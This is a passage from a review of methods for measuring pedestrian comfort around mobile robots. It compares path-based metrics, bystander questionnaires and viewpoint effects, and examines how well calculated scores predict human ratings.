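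That baseline is a stationary robot, not an absent one. If the robot has already parked in a doorway, both predicted paths go around it, so the measure doesn't count the detour. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that an absent robot could also serve as the baseline, but chose a stationary one for simplicity. In fifteen test runs per method, collisions with pedestrians fell from 20 with an earlier method to 1 with theirs. But they had also trained the robot to stay out of personal space, so the result doesn't show how much the perturbation measure contributed.

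Recordings of real encounters also cannot show the path a pedestrian would otherwise have taken. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) describes a study in which researchers altered a robot's movements in recorded scenes and showed people the resulting videos. The researchers left the pedestrians' paths unchanged because they could not predict how the pedestrians would have responded to the new movements. Viewers can therefore judge whether the robot looks better, but not whether pedestrians would have made smaller detours.

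### A study that measured both paths

Stratton and colleagues measured the paths of robots and people in the same encounters and asked the people about their discomfort. Participants worked in pairs in a square 3.5 m across, building towers from coloured blocks at six small tables. The layout made them cross paths with each other and with a robot, which drove between the tables at up to 0.3 m/s. The researchers told participants that the robot was monitoring their progress. Of the 80 people in the analysis, half met a slim robot of about 25 kg at the University of Michigan, and half met a bulky one of about 227 kg at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse.

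Each pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes, with a different version of the robot's software in each. The first version ignored people, the second assumed they would stand still, and the third assumed they would keep their current speed and direction. The fourth predicted their movements with a neural network, and the fifth assumed that people and the robot would cooperate to avoid each other.

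The researchers calculated goals reached per second, path irregularity and average acceleration for both the people and the robot. After each trial, participants filled in questionnaires about discomfort and workload. Before collecting the data, the researchers had decided to treat smoother walking (lower acceleration) as a sign of comfort and more direct walking as a sign of low workload, so the study tested these two proxy measures as well as five robots.

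The proxies performed poorly. As the robot's predictions became more accurate, people accelerated less and became less productive, but their discomfort ratings did not reliably change. Their paths became more direct in Michigan and less direct in Toulouse. Workload ratings were not reliably related to accuracy at either site.

People walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them. Some said it seemed more predictable, which may be why they rarely had to slow down or speed up. Yet participants reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the neural network. Path irregularity matched reported discomfort in one comparison. People took the least direct paths around the robot that expected cooperation and found it less comfortable than the two that assumed people would stand still or keep going.

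People in Michigan walked more smoothly and directly than people in Toulouse but reported more discomfort, which complicates the use of path measures to assess comfort. Stratton and colleagues suggest that the smaller robot in Michigan was easier to walk around and ignore. Participants there often reached past it to place a block, and the robot then got stuck near the table and kept getting in their way. The researchers could not separate the effect of robot size from other differences between the sites, such as culture and the participants' ages.

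At both of the study's sites, people walked faster when the robot took a less direct path. In Toulouse, people also took straighter paths when the robot's path was less straight, and discomfort was higher when the robot drove faster and more directly. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, but they are a reason not to assume that a low irregularity score for a robot is good for the people around it.

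All five versions of the robot moved around the workspace, and the only trial with a stationary robot was for practice. The two participants also had to avoid each other, so their path irregularity includes turning that the robot did not cause. The results can show that one version disturbed people more than another, but not how much any version disturbed them compared with having no robot.

### Path entanglement and social work

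Topological complexity, or path entanglement, measures how much the paths of a robot and the people around it wind around one another. If time is drawn as a third dimension, the paths become strands of a braid, and the index is higher when the braid is more tangled. A robot that stays on its side of the lobby adds little to the index, while one that passes in front of the nurse, behind his colleague and then in front of the nurse again adds more. Gao and Huang explain that greater entanglement makes encounters more likely, and cite evidence that simpler patterns are easier to read.

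The index can be calculated without estimating where people would have walked. But it does not reflect how closely people pass each other, since passing the nurse at 0.2 m and at 2 m can produce the same braid. It also depends on everyone's destinations, because two people who have to swap sides will cross paths even if both are polite about it.

Social work adds up the repulsive forces in the Social Force Model. *Metrics vs Surveys*, which compares calculated scores with people's ratings, gives the formula as

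SW = W_r + Σ W_p,i

The first term, W_r, adds up the strength of the forces that people and obstacles exert on the robot along its path. Each W_p,i adds up the strength of the forces that the robot exerts on one pedestrian, i, within 5 m. The paper reports both the total and the average per second.

Only the second term concerns how much the robot disturbs bystanders. A robot that squeezes along a wall to give the nurse more room may lower his term and raise its own, leaving the total unchanged. The forces also come from the model, so a high value means the model predicts that the nurse felt pushed aside, whether or not he moved.

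### Where path measures fail

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line across the corridor, just in front of the nurse. The nurse, who was walking at 1.4 m/s, stops for four seconds and then continues along the same line. Both paths have zero irregularity. The Fréchet distance between the nurse's actual path and his undisturbed one is also zero, because it compares the shapes of paths and ignores timing. The formula in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning* is undefined while he stands still, because it divides by his speed.

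The stop does show up in travel time and acceleration. If he takes a second to brake and another to get going again, a 14 m walk takes him 15 seconds instead of 10. The perturbation measure in *SACSoN* would also register a predicted stop, because it compares where the person is at each moment. To measure the robot's contribution, *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity* projects a rectangle ahead of the robot and each person, making it longer the faster they move, and calculates the share of the trip during which the robot's rectangle overlaps with someone else's. This identifies a robot that is about to cut someone off even if that person brakes in time.

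People can also refuse to give way. Stratton and colleagues calculated Responsibility for the people and the robot, and found that people did less than the robot to avoid collisions at both sites. In Michigan their average was slightly negative (−0.04), so on balance they moved towards a collision. A person who walks straight at a robot until it moves has a direct path and loses no time, but may still be annoyed that it was there.

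A curious visitor causes the opposite error. She leaves her route to look at the robot, walks around it and arrives late, so her irregularity, deviation and lost time are all high although she enjoyed herself. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that people may approach a robot out of interest or not react to it at all, but they left both cases to future work because avoidance was more common in their recordings. In their simulation the robot only repels pedestrians, so curious behavior cannot occur.

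Researchers could separate detours towards the robot from detours away from it, so that they at least don't count the visitor as someone the robot had driven off course. This is an inference from these cases, and none of the studies described here tested it. It would not fully solve the problem, because a person may also walk up to a robot to push it out of the way.

### Whether 0.72 is a good score

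Gao and Huang ask whether a path irregularity of 0.72 is "good". They note that answering requires reference points, which are hard to obtain and may depend on the surroundings and culture.

The answer also depends on the formula. Under the original definition, 0.72 radians per metre is about 41 degrees of unnecessary turning per metre, or more than a full circle over 10 m. That is four times the score of the robot that took the wide detour across the lobby. It would be hard to justify in an empty lobby but might be reasonable in a dense crowd, where Guzzi and colleagues would expect any robot's irregularity to rise. Under the definition in *SocNavBench*, 0.72 radians means the robot pointed 41 degrees away from its goal on average, which it might have done without wobbling.

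A person's path irregularity is most useful when compared with their baseline, which is their irregularity without the robot. If the nurse's irregularity is 0.72 with the robot in the lobby and 0.70 without it, the robot added almost no turning. If his baseline is 0.20, most of the turning is probably a response to the robot, although he may just have been following it to see where it was going.

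## Asking bystanders with questionnaires

A recording of a nurse changing his path near a robot can't show whether he was avoiding the robot or following it to see where it was going. A researcher can ask him, but many standard robot questionnaires come from research on people who use a robot or have agreed to watch one, so the questions don't always fit someone who was only walking past.

### Five instruments

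Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009) published Godspeed, a set of five short questionnaires for robot developers, in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety*. One questionnaire covers perceived safety, which they define as the user's sense of danger and level of comfort while dealing with the robot. Respondents rate their own feelings on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent (at rest) to surprised.

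The third scale runs from good to bad and the other two from bad to good, so a researcher has to reverse its scores before averaging the three. Otherwise, a completely frightened nurse (1, 1 and 5) averages 2.3 instead of 1, and a completely calm one (5, 5 and 1) averages 3.7 instead of 5.

Bartneck and colleagues tested the final wording on 16 people, who watched an industrial robot arm do two tasks at three speeds. The faster the arm moved, the more anxious, agitated and surprised they felt. They only watched, which makes them more like bystanders than the word "user" suggests. But unlike a nurse with a patient waiting, they had nothing else to do.

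The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) builds on Godspeed and on psychological research into how people judge one another. According to *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), an entry in George Mason University's online HRI Scale Database, respondents judge how closely 18 words fit "the category robots". Six of the words measure discomfort: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. People can answer that prompt without having met a particular robot, so researchers interested in one robot have to adapt the prompt. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, used the scale with people who handed objects to a robot and found that the six discomfort words measured a single attribute. That result supports using RoSAS with people who deal with a robot directly, but is weaker evidence for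 using it with passers-by.

Barchard, Lapping-Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Perceived Social Intelligence of Robots*, wrote 20 Perceived Social Intelligence (PSI) scales, each with four statements about how socially skilled a robot seems, such as "notices human presence", "anticipates people's behavior" and "is impolite". They tested the scales on 296 people in the United States, who watched five videos of robots with people. In one video, a small humanoid robot did community service for shoplifting batteries and then stole more. Viewers rated it more socially competent than two of the other robots, but also ruder and more hostile than any of them, so a high score for social competence doesn't show that people are at ease.

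The Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES) comes from research on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in machines. The HRI Scale Database's *Human Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES)* (2025) lists the scale's four words for disturbance as creepy, scary, uncanny and weird. Respondents rate how well each word fits the robot, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("totally").

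Existence acceptance is the only one of the five developed specifically for bystanders. Zeng and colleagues measured it with one question, "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?", which people answered on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

The HRI Scale Database also scores many scales out of 100 on how well they meet guidelines for psychological questionnaires. RoSAS gets 85 and Godspeed 23. These scores don't show whether a scale suits bystanders, and they can be too high. For example, RoSAS gets credit for defining what it measures, although according to its entry, its developers never explicitly defined discomfort.

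### Which of them suit a passer-by

| Instrument | What the respondent judges | Fit for someone who never chose to meet the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed, perceived safety | Their own feelings | Good: three quick ratings, but none for annoyance |
| RoSAS, discomfort | Robots in general, unless the researcher changes the prompt | Partial: strong words, and none for being in the way |
| PSI | The robot's social skills and manners | Partial: a few statements fit, but most require watching the robot for some time |
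| HRIES, disturbance | How creepy or strange the robot seems | Partial: better for odd looks than for bad driving |
| Existence acceptance | Whether such robots may be there at all | Good for approval, but not a measure of comfort |

These judgments are inferences from the wording, since nobody has compared all five instruments on the same passers-by. The main difficulty is that RoSAS, PSI and HRIES are about the robot's character. A nurse who saw a plain white box for four seconds may have no view on whether it is compassionate or uncanny, but will still circle a number if given the form. Questions about his own feelings are easier to answer.

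Some PSI statements match bystanders' complaints. In the Stockholm corridor experiment, people objected that the robot had ignored them, and "notices human presence" covers that directly. Barchard and colleagues allow researchers to use only the scales or statements they need. They also identify the Unobtrusiveness scale in another questionnaire, the Social Response to Robots Scales, as the only scale that measures whether a robot seems to interrupt people and interfere with their work.

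The best questions for the nurse may be simpler than any of these. Gao and Huang describe a field study in a shopping mall in which researchers asked people whether the robot had obstructed them, whether they could keep their preferred speed, and what they thought of the encounter overall. A form for passers-by should probably include the answer "I didn't notice it", so that people who paid no attention don't have to invent an opinion.

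### Asking without words

Researchers can also look for physical signs of discomfort. Skin conductivity and heart rate indicate arousal as it happens, but Bartneck and colleagues point out that they can't distinguish anger from joy. They also don't always match people's ratings. In a virtual-reality experiment that Bartneck and colleagues review, people reported more fear and surprise when a robot moved faster, but their heart rates were unrelated to its motion. In experiments with the industrial arm, however, sensor readings correlated strongly with what people reported. Wearing a sensor also changes the bystander's situation, because a nurse who has agreed to wear one knows that he is in a study and is no longer an ordinary passer-by.

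Another option is to code behaviour, which means watching people and recording particular reactions by fixed rules. BEHAVE-II, an instrument that Gao and Huang describe, includes facial expressions, gaze, and the direction and length of the step a person takes when a robot enters their personal space. Software might be able to extract some of these from camera images quickly enough for the robot to change course, whereas a questionnaire filled in afterwards comes too late for that. But a nurse would also step aside for a colleague with a trolley, so stepping aside for a robot may show politeness rather than discomfort.

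### Comfort, safety and expectation

Studies of passing distance often rely on one question, which varies between studies. In *What is Appropriate?*, Neef, Zabel and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choice of question matters. They analysed two experiments with 40 people each, one at a Bosch laboratory in Germany and one at a Bosch laboratory in California. Participants stood still in a mock hallway 2.9 m wide. In some trials the robot passed them at a sideways distance of 0.2 to 0.6 m, and in others it approached from the front to a distance of 0.5 to 1.1 m.

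The robot in Germany was a box-shaped transport assistant 1.05 m high. The one in California was Beam, a screen on a wheeled stand about 1.6 m high. Half of the Californian participants saw a blank screen, and the other half saw the live face of an employee who was secretly steering it. After each of ten trials, participants answered questions on five-point scales:

- **Comfort:** whether the robot's movement had made them feel uncomfortable
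- **Safety:** how safe they had felt around it
- **Expectation:** whether it had moved exactly as they expected
- **Distance:** whether it had come too close
- **General acceptance:** six statements, for example that its movement was polite, predictable or strange

Scores on all five measures tended to rise with distance, steeply at first and then more slowly. But the measures gave significantly different scores at every distance. For sideways passes, the choice of measure affected scores almost as strongly as distance did (partial eta squared, an effect size, was 0.37 for the choice of measure and 0.47 for distance).

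Part of that effect is unsurprising, because the distance question had its own answer scale, from "much too close" to "not too close at all", and a 3 on that scale need not equal a 3 for comfort. More seriously, the gaps between measures changed with distance. Which measure was stricter depended on the distance, so researchers can't convert safety ratings into comfort ratings by adding a constant. If a hospital wanted its robots to pass at the distance where the average rating reaches 4, that distance would depend on which question it had asked.

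The transport assistant scored best of the three robots on the distance question and worst on comfort. Neef and colleagues use this to show that a different question can reverse a ranking, but the evidence for a full reversal is limited because the differences in comfort between the robots were not statistically significant. The robots also had different raters, mostly Germans for the transport assistant and mostly Americans for Beam, so differences between the robots' scores may partly reflect differences between the raters.

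Answers to the different measures did go together, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.81. Neef and colleagues therefore propose combining them into one score for appropriateness. The combined scale had good internal consistency, meaning that people who gave high answers to some of its questions tended to give high answers to the rest. (Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for this, was between 0.72 and 0.89, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.)

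The score is an average of ten answers, six of which are about general acceptance and only one about comfort. Someone who gave the lowest possible comfort rating but 4 out of 5 on everything else would still score 3.7. A combined score may be useful for choosing a robot's passing distance, but it is a poor measure of comfort.

### The same robot from three viewpoints

Ratings also depend on the rater's viewpoint. Many studies show people a robot from above, because simulators produce that view easily. *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared this view with those of pedestrians near the robot. In the study, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets watched two groups of three pedestrians walk towards each other while a robot drove through. Each participant saw the scene from above, through the eyes of the pedestrian nearest the robot (0.95 m at the closest point), and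 through the eyes of the one farthest from it (2.53 m).

The robot followed either a path from a conventional planner or one from a method that the same group had trained to disturb pedestrians as little as possible. In a third version, it took the second path but also slowed down and nodded its head at the participant. After each of the nine combinations, participants rated the robot on the four disturbance words from HRIES and on four words for sociability (warm, likeable, trustworthy and friendly).

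| Viewpoint | Disturbance (1 to 7) | Sociability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| From above | 2.26 | 3.96 |
| Far pedestrian | 2.23 | 4.22 |
| Near pedestrian | 2.74 | 3.71 |

The figures are averages over the three versions of the robot. Disturbance was significantly higher from close by than from farther off or from above. Sociability was significantly lower from close by than from farther off, but the view from above didn't differ reliably from either. The overhead view gave roughly the same disturbance rating as the far pedestrian's view. It missed the extra disturbance to the person the robot passed most closely, which is a problem for any rating people give from above.

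In *Perceived Social Intelligence as Evaluation of Socially Navigation*, Honour, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer (2021) showed 70 people overhead animations and had them fill in a 20-statement version of PSI. Viewers gave higher scores to a robot that joined the back of a queue than to one that pushed in at the front, and to one that joined a group at its edge than to one that cut into the middle. But in an art gallery, a robot that crossed a visitor's personal space and stopped in front of the picture scored about the same as one that kept to the side. Perhaps viewers didn't mind the close approach, or perhaps, given the results in *Point of View*, it looks harmless when seen from above.

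The effect in virtual reality was modest. Even when the robot passed at 0.95 m, average disturbance was well below the middle of the scale. The result is compatible with the Eindhoven corridor experiment. Comfort there stopped improving noticeably at about 90 cm, but the experiment only tested distances up to 130 cm. Agrawal and colleagues note that a real robot might provoke stronger reactions, since it makes noise and could hit someone.

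The nod made the robot seem friendlier but no less disturbing. On the same path, its sociability rating from close by rose from 3.50 to 4.48, while its disturbance rating went from 2.51 to 2.91, which was not a statistically significant change. A hospital that measured only friendliness might wrongly conclude that nodding had made the robot less disturbing.

### What a still image can establish

In the survey by Zeng and colleagues, respondents judged a cleaning robot about a metre high from one picture and a written description. Existence acceptance was slightly higher in Germany than in Japan (5.74 against 5.44 out of 7), but this is weak evidence of a real difference. The p-value was 0.045, and the researchers compared the countries on 21 measures, so they could expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if the countries didn't differ.

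The two groups may also have used the scales differently. Average scores differed significantly between the countries on 13 measures, and on 11 of them the Japanese average was closer to the middle of the scale. Japanese respondents gave lower scores for trust and joy, where averages were at or above the middle, and higher scores for fear, disgust and threat, where averages were below it. They may have been more wary of the robot, but a general preference for moderate answers would produce a similar pattern. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

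In both Germany and Japan, respondents who thought that people around them approved of such robots were more accepting. Acceptance was directly related to anger and to finding the robot useful and interesting in Germany, and to fear, trust and surprise in Japan. Discomfort was indirectly related to acceptance in Japan, through other factors in the model.

Zeng and colleagues describe these links as causal effects, a stronger claim than a one-off survey can support. They also required their statistical model to place acceptance last, so it could not have detected an influence in the other direction. For example, someone who already approves of public robots may feel less fear on seeing one.

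With a still image, everyone sees the same thing, which is hard to arrange with real robots in two countries, and hundreds of people can take part at little cost. An image can reveal first impressions of a robot's looks and opinions about the idea of having it around. The method suits existence acceptance fairly well, because residents can have an opinion about cleaning robots in their city without having encountered one.

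A picture is much less suited to measuring discomfort, because respondents don't experience the robot humming, cutting them off or stopping in a doorway. The survey's discomfort scores therefore reflect how the robot looked and how people imagined meeting it. They can't establish how anyone would feel as the robot passed, or whether a different path would have been better.

### What can distort a rating

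**Who takes part.** Gao and Huang note that laboratory studies usually recruit whoever is easy to reach, such as students and local residents. People who enjoy robots may also be more likely to volunteer. Researchers can address this by measuring attitudes beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues used the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale and found that unease about interacting with robots accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in sociability ratings but less than 1 per cent of the variation in disturbance ratings. If that holds in larger groups, a sample of enthusiasts would inflate sociability ratings but have little effect on disturbance ratings. Researchers can also question people who happened to meet the robot, though those who stop to answer are volunteers too.

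Long questionnaires can tire respondents. In the PSI study, each person made 400 ratings in a two-hour session, rating five videos on 80 statements each, and also filled in other scales. Barchard and colleagues offer a short form with the best statement from each scale. It correlated almost perfectly with the full version and ranked the five robots in the same order, although the agreement is partly automatic because the full version contains the same statements. Neef and colleagues warn that single questions are prone to error, which limits how far a questionnaire can be shortened. Researchers can also check whether people are still paying attention. Zeng and colleagues used two attention checks and excluded 82 of their 427 respondents for failing at least one.

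**Politeness.** People may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. Bartneck and colleagues suggest hiding the purpose of a questionnaire by mixing the questions and adding irrelevant ones, such as a scale from optimistic to pessimistic. Hiding the purpose may not be enough when another person is present. In the Neef study, an experimenter stood behind the participants during the trials in Germany. In California, people who saw the employee's face on Beam's screen rated the robot as more appropriate at 30 cm than people who saw a blank screen. The researchers concluded that closer distances are appropriate for robots that show a face, but participants may also have been reluctant to complain about a robot that showed someone's face. Nobody has tested this. A researcher could do so by showing a recorded face and letting people answer in private.

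**Memory.** People answer a questionnaire after the event, when they may have forgotten how they felt or may judge the whole encounter by its outcome. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking after every pass, or by having people say what they are thinking as the robot moves, as Neef and colleagues suggest. Bartneck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 28 people in a mock living room used a handheld slider to show how comfortable they were from moment to moment. They signalled discomfort when the robot blocked their way, moved behind them or was on course to hit them, but the researchers considered only seven people's data reliable. Honour and colleagues point out that people find it hard to take part in an encounter and note their feelings about it at the same time. They used onlookers instead, which brings back the problem of viewpoint.

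An average can hide severe discomfort among a minority. If 90 of 100 nurses rate their discomfort as 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other ten rate it as 7, the average is only 1.6. *It almost wanted to hurt someone* studied a robot designed to be creepy and found only moderate average disturbance on HRIES, but people disagreed sharply, describing the robot as anything from "angry and unfriendly" to "cool". The simplest remedy is to publish the full spread of answers and the share of people above some level of discomfort. Gao and Huang also recommend reporting characteristics such as age, personality and culture, which could help show who is uncomfortable. With only 24 participants, though, a reaction that one person in a hundred has will probably not appear.

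### Ratings as the gold standard

The best argument for relying on ratings is that they reveal discomfort that other measures miss. In the block-building study by Stratton and colleagues, people walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, but their questionnaire answers showed that they were less comfortable with it than with the robot that used a neural network. Gao and Huang point out that distance formulas usually give everyone the same personal space. A questionnaire lets people report that they want more room than average.

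Critics can reply that a standard should give the same result whoever applies it, but ratings change with the wording, the viewpoint and the people who volunteer. Bartneck and colleagues add that researchers have no true value to check a rating against, and that the same experiment might turn out differently in twenty years, once people are used to robots. They recommend using Godspeed scores only to compare robots, not as absolute values.

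The person who met the robot is the best available source on how the encounter felt, but no particular questionnaire should be treated as the gold standard. Ratings are most trustworthy when the same people answer the same question about two robots they have just met, because many of the distortions then affect both scores about equally.

An average discomfort of 2.3 out of 7 is hard to interpret without a reference point, as is a path irregularity of 0.72. A useful reference point would be the same nurses' ratings of a colleague who pushes a trolley past them at the same distance. The experiments that Neef and colleagues analysed included two hypothetical questions about how the robot compared with a human, but they did not report the answers because these fell outside their research question.

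## How well calculated scores match people's ratings

A hospital can't ask everyone who passes its delivery robot how comfortable they felt, so a formula that could predict their answers would help. In the block-building study by Stratton and colleagues, neither of two measures of how people walk reliably tracked discomfort. Other researchers have tested longer lists of measures, including the distance and zone measures that many benchmarks use.

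### Eleven measures and seventy raters

In October 2025, Trepella, Martini and colleagues published *Metrics vs Surveys*, which compares eleven calculated measures with the opinions of 70 people from Italy, Spain and France. They recorded a small wheeled robot moving among up to three people in a laboratory in eight situations, such as passing, overtaking, a blind corner and a curious person chasing the robot. They recorded each situation three times, with different steering settings each time, for 24 runs in total.

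The raters watched top-down animations of the runs and rated each from one to five on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted its path to avoid people. None of these ratings measures comfort directly. The overhead view may also have hidden some of the disturbance to the person nearest the robot, as it did in Agrawal and colleagues' virtual reality study.

Four of the calculated measures describe the robot's efficiency: time to goal, path length, total turning and average speed. The other seven are social measures. They are total social work, social work per second, the average distance to the closest person, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones.

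The researchers used software to sort the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings, and then again by their calculated measures. If the measures capture what people see, the two groupings should be similar. The adjusted Rand index measures this similarity by counting how many of the 276 pairs of runs are either together in both groupings or apart in both, then correcting for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

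All eleven measures together scored −0.04, so they matched the raters' grouping no better than a random grouping would. The researchers then tried every combination of measures. The best one scored 0.54 and combined average speed, social work per second, average distance to the closest person, and the shares of time in the intimate and personal zones. The index would also be 0.54 if the ratings divided the runs into two groups of 12 and the measures put three runs in the wrong group.

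Some of this seemingly good agreement may be luck, because the researchers picked the combination that did best on these 24 runs. Eleven measures form 2,047 combinations. If each combination sorted the runs by coin toss, any one of them would have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of putting at least 21 of the 24 runs in the right group, but the chance that at least one would do so is about 43 per cent. This calculation probably exaggerates the risk, because the real combinations overlap and so are not 2,047 separate attempts. Even so, the chosen combination will probably sort new runs less accurately. Trepella and colleagues did not test it on runs that were not used to choose it, and they acknowledge that 24 runs is a small sample.

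The way the researchers scaled the numbers may partly explain the poor result for all eleven measures. They rescaled each measure within each situation, so the best of the three runs always got a 1, but they only divided the ratings by five. If raters disliked all three runs at the blind corner, all three ratings would be low, but the best run on each measure would still get a 1. This could lower the agreement even for a measure that ranked the three runs in the same order as the raters did.

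Comparing one measure at a time with the ratings avoids having to choose among thousands of combinations. The strongest correlations were for average distance to the closest person, time in the intimate zone, time in the social zone, time to goal and average speed. Distance and zone measures correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and early avoidance, while speed correlated only with early avoidance. Smoothness was the hardest rating to match. Only time to goal reflected it, although the researchers had expected total turning to do so.

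Social work did not closely track any of the four ratings, but social work per second is part of the best combination. It may add information when combined with other measures, or it may be there by chance. For these onlookers, simple measures of closeness worked better than an elaborate model of forces between people. Trepella and colleagues recommend calculated measures only for preliminary screening and still regard surveys as the gold standard.

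### Time-to-collision in a hallway

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk down a hallway 3.2 m wide while a four-wheeled robot came towards them. Each volunteer met the robot five times at the same speed, either 1.4 m/s (a walking pace) or 2.8 m/s (a jog), and rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). An operator steered the robot by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Of the 160 trials, 158 were usable.

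Comfort correlated best with the lowest projected time-to-collision during the encounter. Time-to-collision is the time left until two moving bodies would touch if both kept their speed and direction. It is undefined if they are on course to miss each other, however narrowly. Projected time-to-collision avoids this problem by estimating how soon they would meet if the gap between them kept closing at its current rate. Jafari and colleagues take the measure from their earlier work on electric scooters and do not restate its formula, but a simple version divides the distance by the closing speed.

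A nurse walks at 1.4 m/s, and a robot comes towards him at the same speed along a line 1 m to his side. The projected time from the simple formula falls to 0.71 seconds when the robot is 1 m short of drawing level with him, then rises again. If the robot drives at 2.8 m/s and passes at the same distance, the lowest value is 0.48 seconds. The measure therefore reflects speed as well as distance, which may be why it matched people's ratings slightly better than distance alone.

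| Measure | Distance correlation with comfort | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest projected time-to-collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | below 0.011 |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | below 0.001 |
| Distance at the lowest projected time-to-collision | 0.196 | 0.033 |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

Distance correlation is a statistic between 0 and 1 that detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. The "distance" in its name does not refer to physical distance. The statistic is never negative, so even unrelated quantities tend to score above zero in a small sample. The sharpest curve scored 0.107 with no sign of a real relationship, which gives a rough idea of how much of each score could be noise. By comparison, 0.269 is a modest result, and a lead of 0.05 over minimum distance is too small to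 establish which measure is better.

The relationships may be weaker for an ordinary delivery robot. Jafari and colleagues used high speeds because they expected random differences in people's judgments to hide the relationships at lower speeds. The 32 volunteers were 26 years old on average, and 20 of them were already familiar with mobile robots.

### A predictor that is right in 96 of 145 trials

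Jafari and colleagues combined all six measures into a predictor of comfort. They divided each measure into ranges and gave each range zero, one or two points, judging by eye how comfortable people had been in that range. The predictor classifies an encounter with at least four points in total as comfortable. The researchers counted a person as actually comfortable if they rated their comfort 4 or 5. All six measures were available for 145 trials.

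| | Comfortable (rating 4–5) | Not comfortable (rating 1–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as comfortable | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| Not flagged | 31 | 32 | 63 |
| Total | 95 | 50 | 145 |

The predictor is right in 96 trials (64 + 32), or 66 per cent. Always answering "comfortable" would be right in 95. The researchers' two simpler predictors do worse than that. One flags encounters with a minimum distance of at least 1 m and is right in 82 trials. The other flags those with a projected time-to-collision of at least 0.7 seconds and is right in 72.

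In trials flagged by the combined predictor, 78 per cent of people were comfortable, compared with 49 per cent in the others, so a flagged person was about 1.6 times as likely to be comfortable as an unflagged one. The predictor's odds ratio is higher, at 3.67, because it compares odds rather than percentages. The odds of being comfortable were 64 to 18 (3.56) in flagged trials and 31 to 32 (0.97) in the others, and dividing 3.56 by 0.97 gives 3.67.

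The odds ratio can be high while accuracy barely improves, because about half of the people in unflagged trials were comfortable too. Changing the prediction for those 63 trials from "comfortable" to "not comfortable" corrects 32 predictions and makes 31 wrong, a net gain of one. Accuracy could improve much only if most people in unflagged trials were uncomfortable.

The predictor may still be useful when missing someone's discomfort is worse than raising a false alarm. It identifies 32 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters, whereas always answering "comfortable" identifies none, but it also wrongly flags 31 comfortable encounters. A hospital might accept those false alarms if it would rather have its robot give way needlessly than frighten someone.

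Jafari and colleagues appear to have swapped the precision and recall values for all three predictors. They define precision as the share of flagged people who were comfortable, which here is 64 out of 82, or 0.78. They define recall as the share of comfortable people whom the predictor flagged, which is 64 out of 95, or 0.67. Their specificity, the share of uncomfortable people whom the predictor did not flag, should also be 0.64 instead of 0.51.

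The errors affect their conclusions. They write that the predictors find most comfortable people but struggle to recognise uncomfortable ones, and that the two simpler predictors struggle most. But by their own counts, the distance predictor recognises 70 per cent of uncomfortable people and only 49 per cent of comfortable ones, and the time predictor recognises 80 per cent of uncomfortable people and only 34 per cent of comfortable ones.

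The total of 96 correct answers probably also overstates the predictors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the points and cut-offs using the same trials on which they tested the predictors. They acknowledge this weakness.

### Models trained on ratings

Researchers can train a model to learn how much each measurement matters, instead of assigning points by eye. SN26, the learned measure by Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, scores a robot's whole trip from 0 to 1. On 211 trajectories held out of training, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the raters' scores. The best formula they compared it with was the largest number of people within 0.4 m of the robot at any one time, which correlated at −0.42 (more people nearby went with lower ratings). Total turning correlated at only 0.05, which is consistent with its poor results in *Metrics vs Surveys*.

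SN26 builds on the older formulas by including the distance to the nearest person, collisions and intrusions into personal space among its inputs. Removing either the collision or the intrusion inputs lowered a measure of agreement with the raters from 0.78 to 0.65. Intrusion counts therefore improve the model, even though they are weak predictors by themselves.

The model also accounts for the robot's errand. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read a short description of each errand and estimated factors such as how urgent it was and how far the robot should stay from people. In simulated examples, SN26 gave scores close to zero to a robot that drove slowly while looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire. A robot carrying samples of a deadly virus had to stay farther from people to score well. The researchers found these results sensible but did not report human ratings for these examples.

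SN26's scores differed from individual ratings by 0.16 on average. For control videos that many people had rated, they differed from the average rating by only 0.05. This suggests that much of the error comes from differences between raters, which SN26 could not predict because it had no information about who was rating.

SN26 learned from onlookers, who may judge an encounter differently from the person in it. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well onlookers can guess that person's rating. They created the SEAN TOGETHER dataset by having 60 people in virtual-reality headsets follow a robot through a warehouse. The robot sometimes headed for its goal, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes drove the wrong way. The simulation paused repeatedly so participants could rate how competent and surprising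 the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The participants were the robot's users and did not rate comfort, so the results are only indirect evidence about bystanders' comfort.

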